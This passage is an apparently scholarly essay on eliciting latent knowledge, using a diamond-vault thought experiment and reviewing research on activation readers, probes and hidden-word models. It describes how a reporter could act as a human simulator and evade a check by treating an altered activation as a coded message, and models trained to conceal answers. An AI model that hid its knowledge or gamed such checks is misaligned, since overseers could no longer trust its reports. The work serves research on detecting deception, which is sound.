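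Friedl and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that agents make optimal use of their models. They can then concentrate on a different problem, the evaluation simulator.

Their theorem about error-free training shows that an evaluation simulator may result, but not how likely this is. The theorem wouldn't apply to a training strategy that favoured one optimally performing agent over another, which a strategy might do if it also penalised slow reporters or inspected activations. It therefore doesn't show that every approach to ELK must fail, despite the paper's title. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address the problem of translating between different concepts.

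The theorem also doesn't settle whether a reporter should cover uncomputed consequences, since its agents have none, but similar reasoning applies. One reporter might only translate computed facts, while another also draws consequences from them. If the predictor has computed the answer to every question that people ask in training, both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. If some training scenes contain a theft that people can see but the predictor never inferred, only the reporter that draws consequences answers correctly. Training on correct human answers can therefore push a reporter towards covering consequences, whether or not the predictor knew them.

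### Coverage up to a stated budget

One compromise is to require the reporter to report every consequence that a specified procedure can derive within a specified budget. With a budget of four steps, taken in the original order, it would have to report the theft but wouldn't have to decrypt the message on the phone. Christiano and colleagues already imply a budget by requiring the system to run in a similar time, but they don't give a number.

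Even a modest budget per plan can add up to a long computation if the vault evaluates many plans. At one second of inference each, a million plans would take more than eleven days. Checking only the hundred most promising would take less than two minutes.

The budget for a single plan can also run out quickly. Suppose a forecast takes $10^{15}$ operations and the reporter may use 0.1% as many, or $10^{12}$. If testing a pair of facts takes one operation, the reporter could test every pair among a million facts about twice, but it couldn't test more than a tiny fraction of the sets of five.

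Any limit on the number of inference steps also misses harms that take slightly more steps to infer. If the thief puts the bag in a crate before loading the van, the theft takes five steps to infer instead of four. A reporter limited to four steps, taken in order, would infer that the diamond is off the site but not that it was stolen. Such plans can get through even if nobody designs them to, because if the vault rejects plans when the reporter finds a theft, the remaining plans will include those whose thefts take too many steps to find.

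The owner can partly fix this by requiring evidence of safety instead of a lack of evidence of theft. The vault would then accept a plan only if the reporter could derive, within its budget, that the diamond would still be in the case at 06:00. Adding crates and vans wouldn't help a thief, because a longer route out of the building doesn't make it easier to derive that the diamond stayed. But the vault would also reject safe plans that take too long to verify. The owner might hardly notice if it rejected 5% of safe plans, but it would be of little use if it rejected 95%.

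Christiano and colleagues likewise wanted a reporter to keep looking until it found an argument that the diamond was in the room. But they also found that pressure to answer quickly can favour the wrong reporter. In their example, a robber first doctors the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera has been doctored, it is clear that a human will believe the diamond is safe, even though it is not yet clear whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that a human will think so can therefore answer sooner. If this shortcut saves time in training without causing errors during training, a tight time limit will favour it, and the reporter will then say the diamond is safe even when the robber steals it.

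## Whether a reporter that does its own inference still reports the predictor's knowledge

A reporter that is allowed some inference of its own will sometimes reach conclusions that the predictor never drew. Computing an answer can't by itself mean that a reporter has stopped reporting, because every reporter computes something. Even the direct translator has to search the predictor's map of space for the diamond. So we need to distinguish computations that read the predictor from those that replace it.

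### Three reporters that can all answer "stolen"

Suppose the vault's owner tries three reporters. The *chaining reporter* reads the six facts and works through the four steps to conclude that there was a theft. The human simulator reads only the forecasts for the three sensors and infers what a person reviewing the recordings would infer. The *guessing reporter* reads two facts, that an object from the case went into a bag (F2) and that nobody authorised a removal (F6). It fills in the rest from the general knowledge that objects taken from a display case in a bag at night without permission have usually been stolen.

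| Night | What happened | Chaining reporter | Human simulator | Guessing reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A masked robber smashes the case on camera and drives off with the diamond | Theft | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The original night | Theft | Stolen | Not stolen | Stolen |
| The same, but van 7 stays on the site | No theft yet | Not stolen | Not stolen | Stolen |

If van 7 never leaves, the diamond is still on the site, so by the story's definition nobody has stolen it. The chaining reporter correctly answers "no" because it reads the fact about the van. The human simulator also answers "no", but only because people who see nothing wrong give that answer whether or not the van leaves.

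Training may not reveal the guessing reporter's weakness. Suppose its shortcut is right on 98% of the nights it applies to. A training set with thirty such nights has a $0.98^{30} \approx 55\%$ chance of containing no exception. The guessing reporter would then score as well as the chaining reporter while using less computation.

### Careful readers and students who skip chapters

In 2022 the philosopher Derek Shiller called this kind of difficulty the challenge of "creative interpretation", inferring what a system represents implicitly from what it represents explicitly. Films rarely state how much time passes between two scenes, but viewers can usually tell from the context whether it was an hour or a week. Shiller expected reporters to need the same skill, because a predictor is unlikely to record all its beliefs explicitly. Some may depend on patterns in what it represents, or on what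 is missing.

A reporter might interpret the predictor too freely, deciphering a few parts that are easy to read and guessing the rest from context. Shiller compared this to a student who skips several chapters of a novel and writes a book report by working out what must have happened in them. People can tell a careful reader of a novel from a bluffer, but Shiller saw no obvious way to do this for a system whose representations nobody understands.

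The guessing reporter resembles the student, but the chaining reporter isn't quite like the careful viewer. A film's makers arrange the scenes so that viewers will infer how much time has passed, whereas nobody arranged the six facts to convey a theft. The chaining reporter is more like a reader who works out from scattered family details that two characters must be cousins, though the author never noticed. The reader's inference is sound, but it isn't clear that the book contained the conclusion.

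### Rules for legitimate inference

Requiring a reporter's premises to come from the predictor would not exclude the human simulator, because its premises are the sensor forecasts, which the predictor computed. Requiring premises that the predictor computed before the forecasts would exclude the human simulator but still allow the two facts that the guessing reporter reads. The guessing reporter's general knowledge about bags comes from outside the predictor, but the chaining reporter's rules may come from outside it too.

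A reporter can also take a premise from the predictor that the predictor doesn't treat as true. Shiller pointed out that a predictor might track what a thief or a guard believes. If it represents a guard's belief that the diamond is still in the case, a reporter could mistake that belief for a fact about the diamond and validly infer a false conclusion.

A stricter rule is that the answer must change when a premise changes. If any of the five premises becomes false, the chaining reporter can no longer derive the theft by its original route, whereas the guessing reporter responds only to F2 and F6. But an answer can depend on the predictor's state without translating it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the state as a "random seed" to choose among the possibilities that a human would consider. If a person who saw the recordings would put the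 chance of theft at 30%, the reporter could scramble the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1 and answer "stolen" whenever the number is below 0.3. Almost any change to the activations could then change its answer.

Checking that the answer changes in the right direction would expose this trick. The five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the chaining reporter derives a theft in only one. A reporter that answered "stolen" at random 30% of the time would match it on all 32 with probability $0.3 \times 0.7^{31}$, or about one in 200,000. But to run this check, the owner would need to know which activations carry each premise, and would then already have much of what a reporter is supposed to provide.

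Demski proposed using the reporter itself to find the right changes. The method searches for the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses the reporter's answer to a question, then reruns the later part of the predictor's computation. A person judges whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. The Alignment Research Center found that a reporter could cheat by monitoring one fixed part of the predictor's state. While that part looked normal, the reporter would act as a human simulator. If someone had altered it, the reporter would treat the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and answer as a human would on that supposition. The search would choose the code because a short code is a smaller change than a realistic alteration to everything the predictor represents about the diamond.

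Another rule would restrict the reporter to inferences that the predictor makes on other inputs, as with the budgeted procedures described earlier. This seems the most promising rule because it ties the reporter's reasoning to the predictor's abilities. But the predictor might use the guessing reporter's shortcut to forecast alarms. It probably also has a good model of how people reason, since it has to forecast what guards will write in their log. Christiano and colleagues consider a human simulator that reuses this part of the predictor. It would use the predictor's own rules of inference, but the predictor uses them to forecast what people will think, not to find the diamond.

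Finally, one could require the added work to be small. A limit on the total amount of work would favour the guessing reporter, which joins only two facts. *Towards formalizing universality*, a 2019 post by Christiano, suggests a better version, that whoever attributes a belief to a computation shouldn't be doing the "hard work". If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, it is reasonable to say the program knows that the number is prime. If the program merely stores the number and an interpreter tests whether it is prime, the interpreter has done the hard work. In the vault, the predictor did most of the work of following the bag, and the four joins are easy. But the chaining reporter must find the right five facts among a million by itself, which could be much harder. Christiano acknowledged that this criterion is informal and relied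 on examples to explain it.

### Reasoning as something to translate

Christiano and colleagues didn't think a predictor that reasons would require special techniques. Suppose the predictor stores sentences in an internal language and derives new ones by logic. Each deduction then resembles an update in a Bayes net. It adds an internal fact, which a direct translator for that language can translate like any other.

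That covers inferences the predictor has performed. For the theft, it matters more that the design has the direct translator first fill in the nodes of the human's Bayes net and then answer the question from whichever nodes a human would use. The owner might have one node for the diamond's location and another for whether anyone authorised its removal, and combine them to decide whether someone had stolen it. The last of the four steps would then be human reasoning applied to translated facts, which the design already allows.

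It is less clear whether the reporter may also take the first three steps. In the Bayes-net version, the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the reporter doesn't need to.

Christiano and colleagues expected more difficulty if a predictor trains new models while it runs. The reporter would then have to learn a second, inner reporter for each new model. The reporter might train the inner one only to give the answers a human would give, which would recreate the original problem inside the reporter.

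### Penalties on the reporter's work

Limiting what a reporter computes might also steer training towards the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered adding a penalty $R$ to the loss for wrong answers:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{answer loss} + \lambda R,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters. If the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

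One option is to penalise computation time. The human simulator has to run inference through the human's whole Bayes net to answer even a simple question, while the direct translator might only look up a few nodes. The penalty fails when the predictor is so large that looking things up takes longer than simulating a human. Suppose human simulation takes $10^{10}$ operations however large the predictor is, and translation takes one operation for every thousand of the predictor's nodes. With $10^{10}$ nodes, translation takes $10^7$ operations. With $10^{13}$ nodes the two reporters tie, and beyond that the penalty favours the human simulator.

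Harder training questions might slow down the human simulator more than the direct translator, which can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Encrypted messages wouldn't help if neither reporter could decode them. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would work, and they considered this counterexample more hopeful than their earlier ones. But even a penalty that eliminated the human simulator could favour the guessing reporter over the chaining reporter, because the guessing reporter does less computation.

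A different penalty targets reliance on variables that the predictor computes late. The forecast video comes last, so a reporter that depends on it is suspect. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips after the robber has left. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but the human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the video will reveal the theft. One could therefore penalize each reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads.

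By itself, this penalty would encourage a reporter to read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the predictor's work, which is the most extreme way for a reporter to do its own inference. Christiano and colleagues therefore combined it with a penalty on the reporter's computation. The earlier example of the robber who tampers with the camera first is a counterexample to this combination, because a reporter can compute what a human will believe before it can compute whether the diamond is gone.

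Counting the activations that a reporter reads has similar problems. The Alignment Research Center considered a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world, where each claim's position depends on what the predictor happened to detect first. A reporter that can read only a few fixed positions would often miss the relevant claim. If the reporter can choose which positions to read, it can again stop as soon as it has predicted what a human will believe.

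### How much computation a reporter might need

These penalties assume that direct translation doesn't require too much computation. Demski worried that it might, and distinguished three standards for what a predictor knows. The most demanding standard includes everything one could infer from a complete record of the predictor's computation. If the predictor knows how someone has set up a row of dominoes, the reporter must know how they will fall. By this standard, the predictor knows about the theft, and it may also know the original text of an encrypted message that it has only copied.

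A second standard includes only what a short, fast program could work out from the record. If the program has length $K$ and runs for $T$ steps, the predictor has *L-knowledge* of the answer when

$$K + \log T < L.$$

The program may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must be right. Demski's example is a book that explains a fast sorting algorithm. The book's owner knows, in a practical sense, how to write the algorithm, but the owner of an encrypted copy doesn't.

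Suppose each of the four rules in the vault takes 50 bits to write down and 1,024 steps to apply. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore what it takes to find the facts, the total for the theft is $200 + \log_2 4096 = 212$.

Because the formula takes the logarithm of running time, even a very long computation adds little to the total. Trying all $2^{128}$ keys of a cipher adds only a little over 128. A translator for a real network might be a million bits long, so $L$ would have to be above a million, and the encrypted book would then count as known too. Demski called the definition provisional.

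The least demanding standard requires the predictor to know what it knows. Demski imagined someone who is convinced that water is made of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with chemistry. In a sense, this person knows the chemistry without knowing that they know it. A system can deceive people only if it knows that it could tell them the truth, so meeting this standard might be enough to prevent deception. Demski had no formal version of the standard.

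Christiano replied that a reporter might have to grow without limit as predictors grow, but not necessarily faster than they do. If the reporter always needed only 0.1% as much compute as the predictor, training both would be hardly any harder than training the predictor alone. He based this hope on the use criterion, which might limit a reporter's compute to the amount the predictor uses for the relevant computation, plus a term for the human model.

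A later post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, argued that this bound holds only for a narrow version of ELK. A predictor might represent the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries but not whether the diamond is inside the vault, so the reporter would have to compare them. Other questions would require longer calculations, with no limit on their length or number. The post also objected to the use criterion. Once a screen covers the camera, nothing behind the screen affects the forecast, so the criterion implies that the predictor knows nothing about what happens there.

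The post offers a more modest bound. One can break a question into simpler ones until the predictor's stored facts answer them all, and then add up the cost of the steps. If step $i$ needs a program of length $K_i$ that runs for $T_i$ steps, the total is at most about

$$\sum_i K_i + \log \sum_i T_i.$$

This limits the work needed to answer any fixed list of questions, but not the work needed to answer every question one could ask. A fixed list may be enough for an owner who mainly wants to know whether the diamond is safe.

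The example of the vault's boundaries isn't a strong objection to Christiano's bound, because comparing a position with a boundary is part of what "inside" means, so the term for the human model can cover it. But following the diamond from the case to the bag to the van depends on what happened that night, not on what any word means, so the bound doesn't cover those steps if the predictor never took them.

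### When a faithful translation is wrong

Sometimes the owner would be better off with a reporter that does its own inference. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that permanently feeds all the sensors what they would have shown if nothing had happened. The predictor then no longer needs to track the real diamond, because the diamond will never affect another forecast. To save computation, the predictor could reuse its variable for the real diamond to track the simulated one. A translator that still interpreted this variable as the real diamond would report that the diamond is in the vault, even if the rest of the plan removes it. A reporter that worked through the plan itself could infer that the diamond was gone.

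One could reply that the variable now stands for the simulated diamond, so a better translator would answer "unknown". That would be more honest but still wouldn't locate the diamond. The owner could also ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The post then describes a plan that creates a second AI, too clever for the predictor to follow in detail. If the predictor knows only that the sensors will look normal whatever the second AI does, it may never work out whether tampering occurs.

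Another approach, proposed in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, avoids translation. It finds the normal reason why forecasts show a diamond, then checks whether that reason still applies. On the original night it doesn't, since the forecast shows a stone only because of the glass copy, so the check could raise an alarm without anyone inferring a theft. It would be less useful in the earlier case of the closed box, where the forecast has the same explanation either way.

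### Knowing at least as much as the predictor

*Towards formalizing universality* sets a different goal: an answerer that is at least as well informed as the computation it oversees, wherever its answers come from. People may disagree about what a computation believes, so the answerer has to meet this standard under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the computation. In the vault example, some might attribute only the six facts to the predictor and others the theft as well, but the owner wouldn't need to decide between them.

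Christiano defined "better informed" from the viewpoint of a judge. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the judge's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ the answerer's, and $\mathbb{E}^2$ those attributed to the computation. The answerer *dominates* the computation if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple property $\Phi$ of the two sets of beliefs,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big].$$

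An answerer dominates a computation if the judge still trusts the answerer after learning what both believe. If the answerer puts the chance of theft at 90% and the computation puts it at 10%, the judge will put it at about 90%. A family of answerers is *ascription universal* if, for every computation, the member matched to it dominates it.

This definition can require the answerer to make inferences that the predictor never made. Suppose the judge can take the four steps, and the answerer is 99% sure of each of the five premises but only 10% sure of the theft. A judge who trusted it about the premises would have to put the chance of theft at 95% or more, and so couldn't also trust its 10% estimate. If the judge considers this combination of beliefs possible, the answerer doesn't dominate the predictor. To do so, the answerer would have to draw the conclusion too.

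Christiano also sketched how an answerer might reach the same conclusions as a predictor that reasons well. Suppose a predictor assumes that Bob's eyes twitch more when he lies, and training kept this assumption because it led to good predictions. The answerer can follow the predictor's deductions and check them against past cases. If it initially gives the assumption a 1 in 1,000 chance, and each of twenty independent cases is twice as likely if the assumption is true, the odds rise to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The answerer can then accept the assumption and what follows from it. Christiano was more worried about methods that work well for reasons nobody can state.

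No fixed answerer can dominate every computation, so universality requires more powerful answerers for more powerful predictors. One target Christiano gave in a comment on the post was for an idealised answerer with a budget of $kn$ to dominate one with a budget of $n$, for some constant $k$ above 1. Even $k = 2$ would double the computation, which is well above what ELK allows. Christiano also doubted that any of the practical designs in the post would be universal without additional mechanisms.

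A further problem is that an answerer can be universal for a judge only if it knows everything the judge knows. A debate that Alice decides therefore can't be universal from Bob's viewpoint unless Bob thinks Alice knows everything he does. The definition also guarantees only that the judge doesn't expect the computation to outwit the answerer, though the computation might still do so by luck.

Universality also wouldn't show the owner what the predictor knew. If the answerer reports a theft, the owner can send someone after van 7 without knowing whether the predictor or the answerer inferred the theft. But an investigator who later wanted to know whether the vault's AI had been aware of the theft would still have to separate the predictor's inferences from the answerer's.

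## Tests that separate a reader's inference from the model's

When a probe gives the right answer, either the network or the probe may have computed it. We know the five-number probe computed its answer because, in the story, the predictor never combined the five premises. With a real network, nobody knows in advance whether the network has combined the premises.

The problem is worse for an *activation reader*, a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. It can use its own general knowledge and reasoning to supply a lot of information that isn't in the activations.

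### Why a right answer proves so little

In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues made a simple argument about probes. Write $X$ for a network's input, $H$ for the activations it computes from that input, and $Y$ for a property one might ask about, such as whether a word is a noun. Everything in $H$ comes from $X$, so by Shannon's measure it can't contain more information about $Y$ than $X$ does:

$$I(H;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

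If the input can be reconstructed from the activations, the activations contain as much information about any property of the input as the input itself does. This is true even for a network with random weights. For example, a network that merely copies the number 1591 into its activations has all the information about the number's prime factors. A strong enough reader will find them, although the network did nothing to factor the number.

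Real activations seem to preserve much of the input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from Llama's activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it which currency a country uses. The copy was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% for a reader that received the activations themselves.

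Measuring information therefore can't show whether the model or the reader performed the inference. A test also has to account for how much the reader had to infer, which is why the definition of usable information puts limits on the reader.

### Controls for simple probes

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers studying grammar in language models proposed several controls. The five-number probe is a useful test case for these controls because we already know that the probe itself performs the inference.

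John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019. To check a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network can't have computed labels that were made up after it was trained, so a probe that learns them must have memorised them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real labels and 93% on the random ones, while another scores 95% and 70%. The second probe is less accurate on the real labels, but its selectivity is 25 points instead of 4, so its success is better evidence about the network.

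The five-number probe would pass this test even though it makes the inference itself. There are about 4.3 billion ways to label the 32 combinations of true and false premises "stolen" or "not stolen". A probe that compares a weighted sum of five numbers with a threshold can produce only 94,572 of these labellings, or about one in 45,000, so it can memorise very little.

In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a measure based on *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. One version sends the labels in batches and retrains the probe after each batch. Without a probe, sending 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits. If a probe learns a property from the first 100 labels and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, each remaining label takes 0.152 bits, and the total is $100 + 900 \times 0.152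 \approx 237$ bits. A property that took 500 labels to learn would require about 576 bits, even if the probe ended up equally accurate.

Description length measures how easily a probe can learn to extract a property. The theft is very easy to extract, so a short description wouldn't show that the predictor had computed it.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed a different comparison in 2021. They gave one probe some baseline information and another the same information plus the activations, and credited the activations only with the improvement. For example, the word "flies" is a verb in "time flies" and a noun in "flies bite". A probe given only the word might predict its more common use and be right 60% of the time. If a probe also given the word's activations is right 95% of the time, the network has added information from the surrounding words to those activations.

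For the theft, the right baseline is a reader that receives the five premises as plain numbers. That reader is already right every time, so the activations cannot improve its accuracy, and the predictor correctly gets no credit for the inference. But a predictor that had inferred the theft would get no credit either. The comparison is informative only if the inference is too hard for the reader to make from the premises.

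Another test is to change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes too. This tests whether the model uses a fact, but it can mislead about conclusions. Suppose someone lowers each of the five activations from 1 to 0.8. Their total falls from 5 to 4, and the probe's answer switches to "not stolen". The forecasts may change too, because the predictor uses these activations to forecast the grey strip and the departing van. It would then look as though the predictor had used the conclusion, although it had used only the premises. A proper test would change the conclusion and leave the premises alone, which is impossible here because the model has no separate representation of the conclusion.

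Recent evaluations of activation readers rely mostly on comparisons with the input text and on changes to activations. Simple probes still serve as a baseline.

### Models that hide an answer

To test a reader, researchers want a model that has an answer but doesn't give it. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They could then train a probe on prompts without Bob and test whether it found the true answers when the model gave false ones. The test separates what a model represents from what it outputs, but a probe that worked out the truth by itself would also pass.

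Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of the language model Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy learned from conversations that hinted at one secret word, such as "smile", but never contained it, and the copy was never to say the word either. A model that represents the word has therefore inferred it from its training data.

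The researchers tried several ways of finding the word. One was the *logit lens*, which uses a model's own output layer to convert activations from earlier layers into words. They also used a sparse autoencoder to look for active features that correspond to words. The table gives the results with one guess per attempt.

| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten attempts | Attempts that found the word |
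|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens | 35% | 16.5% |
| Starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret word is", after a few turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Asking another language model to guess from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

The two most successful methods don't need activations, so an activation reader that names the word might have guessed it from traces of the hints. The logit lens finds the word less often, but its successes are better evidence that the model represents the word, because the lens has no training of its own and can't reason about hints. In the "smile" model, the word's probability peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

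### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a general-purpose activation reader from a copy of the target model. The reader's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, and the researchers add one of the target's activation vectors to the reader's own activations at each placeholder. They trained it on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the activations it receives. None of the training activations come from a fine-tuned model.

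The reader found the word 21% of the time in a later set of hidden-word models trained mostly on ordinary chat, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Nobody could have recovered the word from the prompts alone.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then showed them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The reader had to name the person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the openly available models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. The reader had never seen the biographies, so it couldn't have remembered the answers. This is good evidence that it read something from the fine-tuned models, although it was still wrong most of the time. Karvonen and colleagues say it often guesses because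 they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suggest asking the reader several times. On a hidden-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, that answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases. Agreement makes an answer more trustworthy but, like consistency in tests of honesty, doesn't show whether the reader or the model made the inference.

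### What a reader can work out without the activations

Li and colleagues compared activation readers with copies of the same models that received only the text the target had read. They used six kinds of question about well-known facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For Llama, the trained reader and the text-only copy both scored 0.64 on average, while the untrained reader scored 0.38. For Ministral, the text-only copy scored 0.68, higher than both readers. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a reader has learned anything from the target beyond the text the target had read.

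They then gave the reader and the target different knowledge. When only the target had learned invented facts about invented people, both kinds of reader scored zero. When only the reader had learned such facts, a faithful reader should also have scored zero, since the target had not learned them. But the trained reader named the right favourite food 45% of the time. Apparently it recovered the person's name from the activations and answered from the facts it had learned. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

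A reader that recovers the text and answers from it, which is called *text inversion*, resembles the human simulator. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for this by keeping the text the same and changing the model's situation. They gave a model either a complete puzzle or one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. At one point in its response to the incomplete puzzle, they made the model write exactly the same words as for the complete one, and gave the reader only the activations for those words. A reader that recognised the model's confusion should have answered differently for the two puzzles, but it gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It is also possible that those activations didn't represent the missing fact.

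In a second test, Jakkli and colleagues changed a mistake earlier in the model's reasoning and asked the reader why the model was about to reconsider. The reader updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, each time by repeating a word from just before the activations it received. On politically censored topics, the reader did at least as well without activations, because it had already learned the censored facts.

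Bauer and colleagues tried to train readers not to rely on text inversion. They had a language model split a piece of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that text. With this and other changes, the reader's score on their test suite rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. They also found that when asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, the original reader scored 2.10 out of 5 using activations for the last 50 tokens, higher than Qwen itself scored using the full text.

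Activations seem to help less with predicting what a model would do in a different situation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether tools that read activations help predict when an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how to use them. The same kinds of tools did help find behaviours that researchers had trained into models, possibly because those behaviours leave information in the activations that isn't in the transcript.

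A reader can also fail to report information that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) trained readers on the activations of models that were each hiding a word. For the models that gave helpful hints, a reader trained on the original, unmodified model found the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for readers trained on a model with a different hidden word and 35% for readers trained on a model with the same word. Bersia and Gaintseva had expected training on a particular model to make a reader better at finding that model's word. Probes could still detect the word inside the readers that failed to report it. If a reader answers "unknown", the target model may still have reached the conclusion.

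### Descriptions that researchers can edit

A reader asked "Has someone stolen the diamond?" can guess the answer. A *natural language autoencoder* avoids this by describing an activation without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that uses two copies of the target model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation.

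This design lets researchers test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit", which the model hadn't written yet. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Since the effect matched the edit, the model had probably represented its rhyme in advance. A similar test on a conclusion would need comparison edits, because random changes to the activations can also change what a model writes.

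Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that a reader with only one activation is probably less able to make further inferences than a model with the full text, but they warn that the reader could still infer more than the activation encodes. This could explain one of their own results. They studied a model that had learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study of errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations sometimes named the study, even though the autoencoder's training data never mentioned it. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the model, so its weights already contained information about the study. A faint trace of the study in the activations might have been enough for the autoencoder to supply the name.

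In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language, using either the text or descriptions of a few of its own activations on that text. Qwen was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions. Perhaps it had inferred these traits while processing the text but couldn't report them when asked. Alternatively, the model that wrote the descriptions may have learned to infer them during its extra training. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a strong enough reader could infer the traits without Qwen's activations.

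They also tested descriptions of Qwen's activations from just before it answered a maths problem without writing out any steps. A judge checked whether each description mentioned a plausible method, given the problem and Qwen's answer. But a describer that recovered the problem could suggest a plausible method that Qwen hadn't used. Bazzani and Mossing improved the describer on several tests by giving it activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. The extra input makes the describer less likely to miss something, but also gives it more material for its own inferences.

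### A proposed experiment

Most of these studies concern facts that a model has stored, read or used. Testing the vault case requires a conclusion that follows from what a model computes but that the model never needs. The experiment below is a proposal, and the results in its table are invented.

A small transformer, the predictor, reads coded commands to a machine that handles five identical boxes. The first command puts a diamond in one of the boxes, and each of the next six swaps the contents of two boxes. The predictor is trained to forecast which lids will move, which pushes it to decode every command, but no forecast depends on where the diamond ends up. Finding the diamond requires following it through the swaps. Always guessing the starting box would be right only about 21% of the time.

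After the predictor is trained, three readers of the same design learn to name the diamond's final box. One receives the predictor's activations, another the bare premises (the starting box and the decoded list of swaps), and the third only the coded commands. The researchers increase the number of sequential steps the readers may take and record how many each reader needs to reach 95% accuracy on new sequences. With no steps, a reader can only look up facts that its input represents directly, so it can't follow the swaps. Before comparing the readers, the researchers would check that the activation reader can look up each swap.

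They would also need a second predictor, trained on the same commands and also to forecast what a camera sees when a guard opens one of the boxes at the end. This forecast requires the diamond's position. If the activation reader can't find the position in the second predictor, its failure to find it in the first wouldn't show that the position was missing there.

| Possible result | Steps needed from the activations | Steps needed from the bare premises | Steps needed from the commands |
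|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 10 |

In result A, the predictor has tracked the diamond although no forecast required it. It has performed the inference, so on all three views of the vault case it knows where the diamond is. If predictors regularly did this, the view that a predictor knows whatever follows from what it has computed would rarely mislead anyone. No result could refute that view, because the diamond's position follows from the premises in every row.

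Result B would support the view that the predictor doesn't know the conclusion. A reader with access to its activations could skip the four steps of decoding the commands but would still have to do all six steps of following the diamond. Result B is the closest match to the vault story.

Result C would favour describing knowledge relative to an inference budget. The predictor has done the equivalent of four of the six steps, perhaps by combining some of the swaps, and a plain yes or no would leave out this partial progress. The budget view also allows for result B, where the predictor would count as knowing the diamond's position given six more steps.

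Changing the activations wouldn't help choose between these views for the first predictor, because none of its forecasts depends on the diamond's position. Even result A would show only that the predictor had worked out the position, so anyone who thinks a belief must guide later computation could still deny that the predictor has a belief about it.
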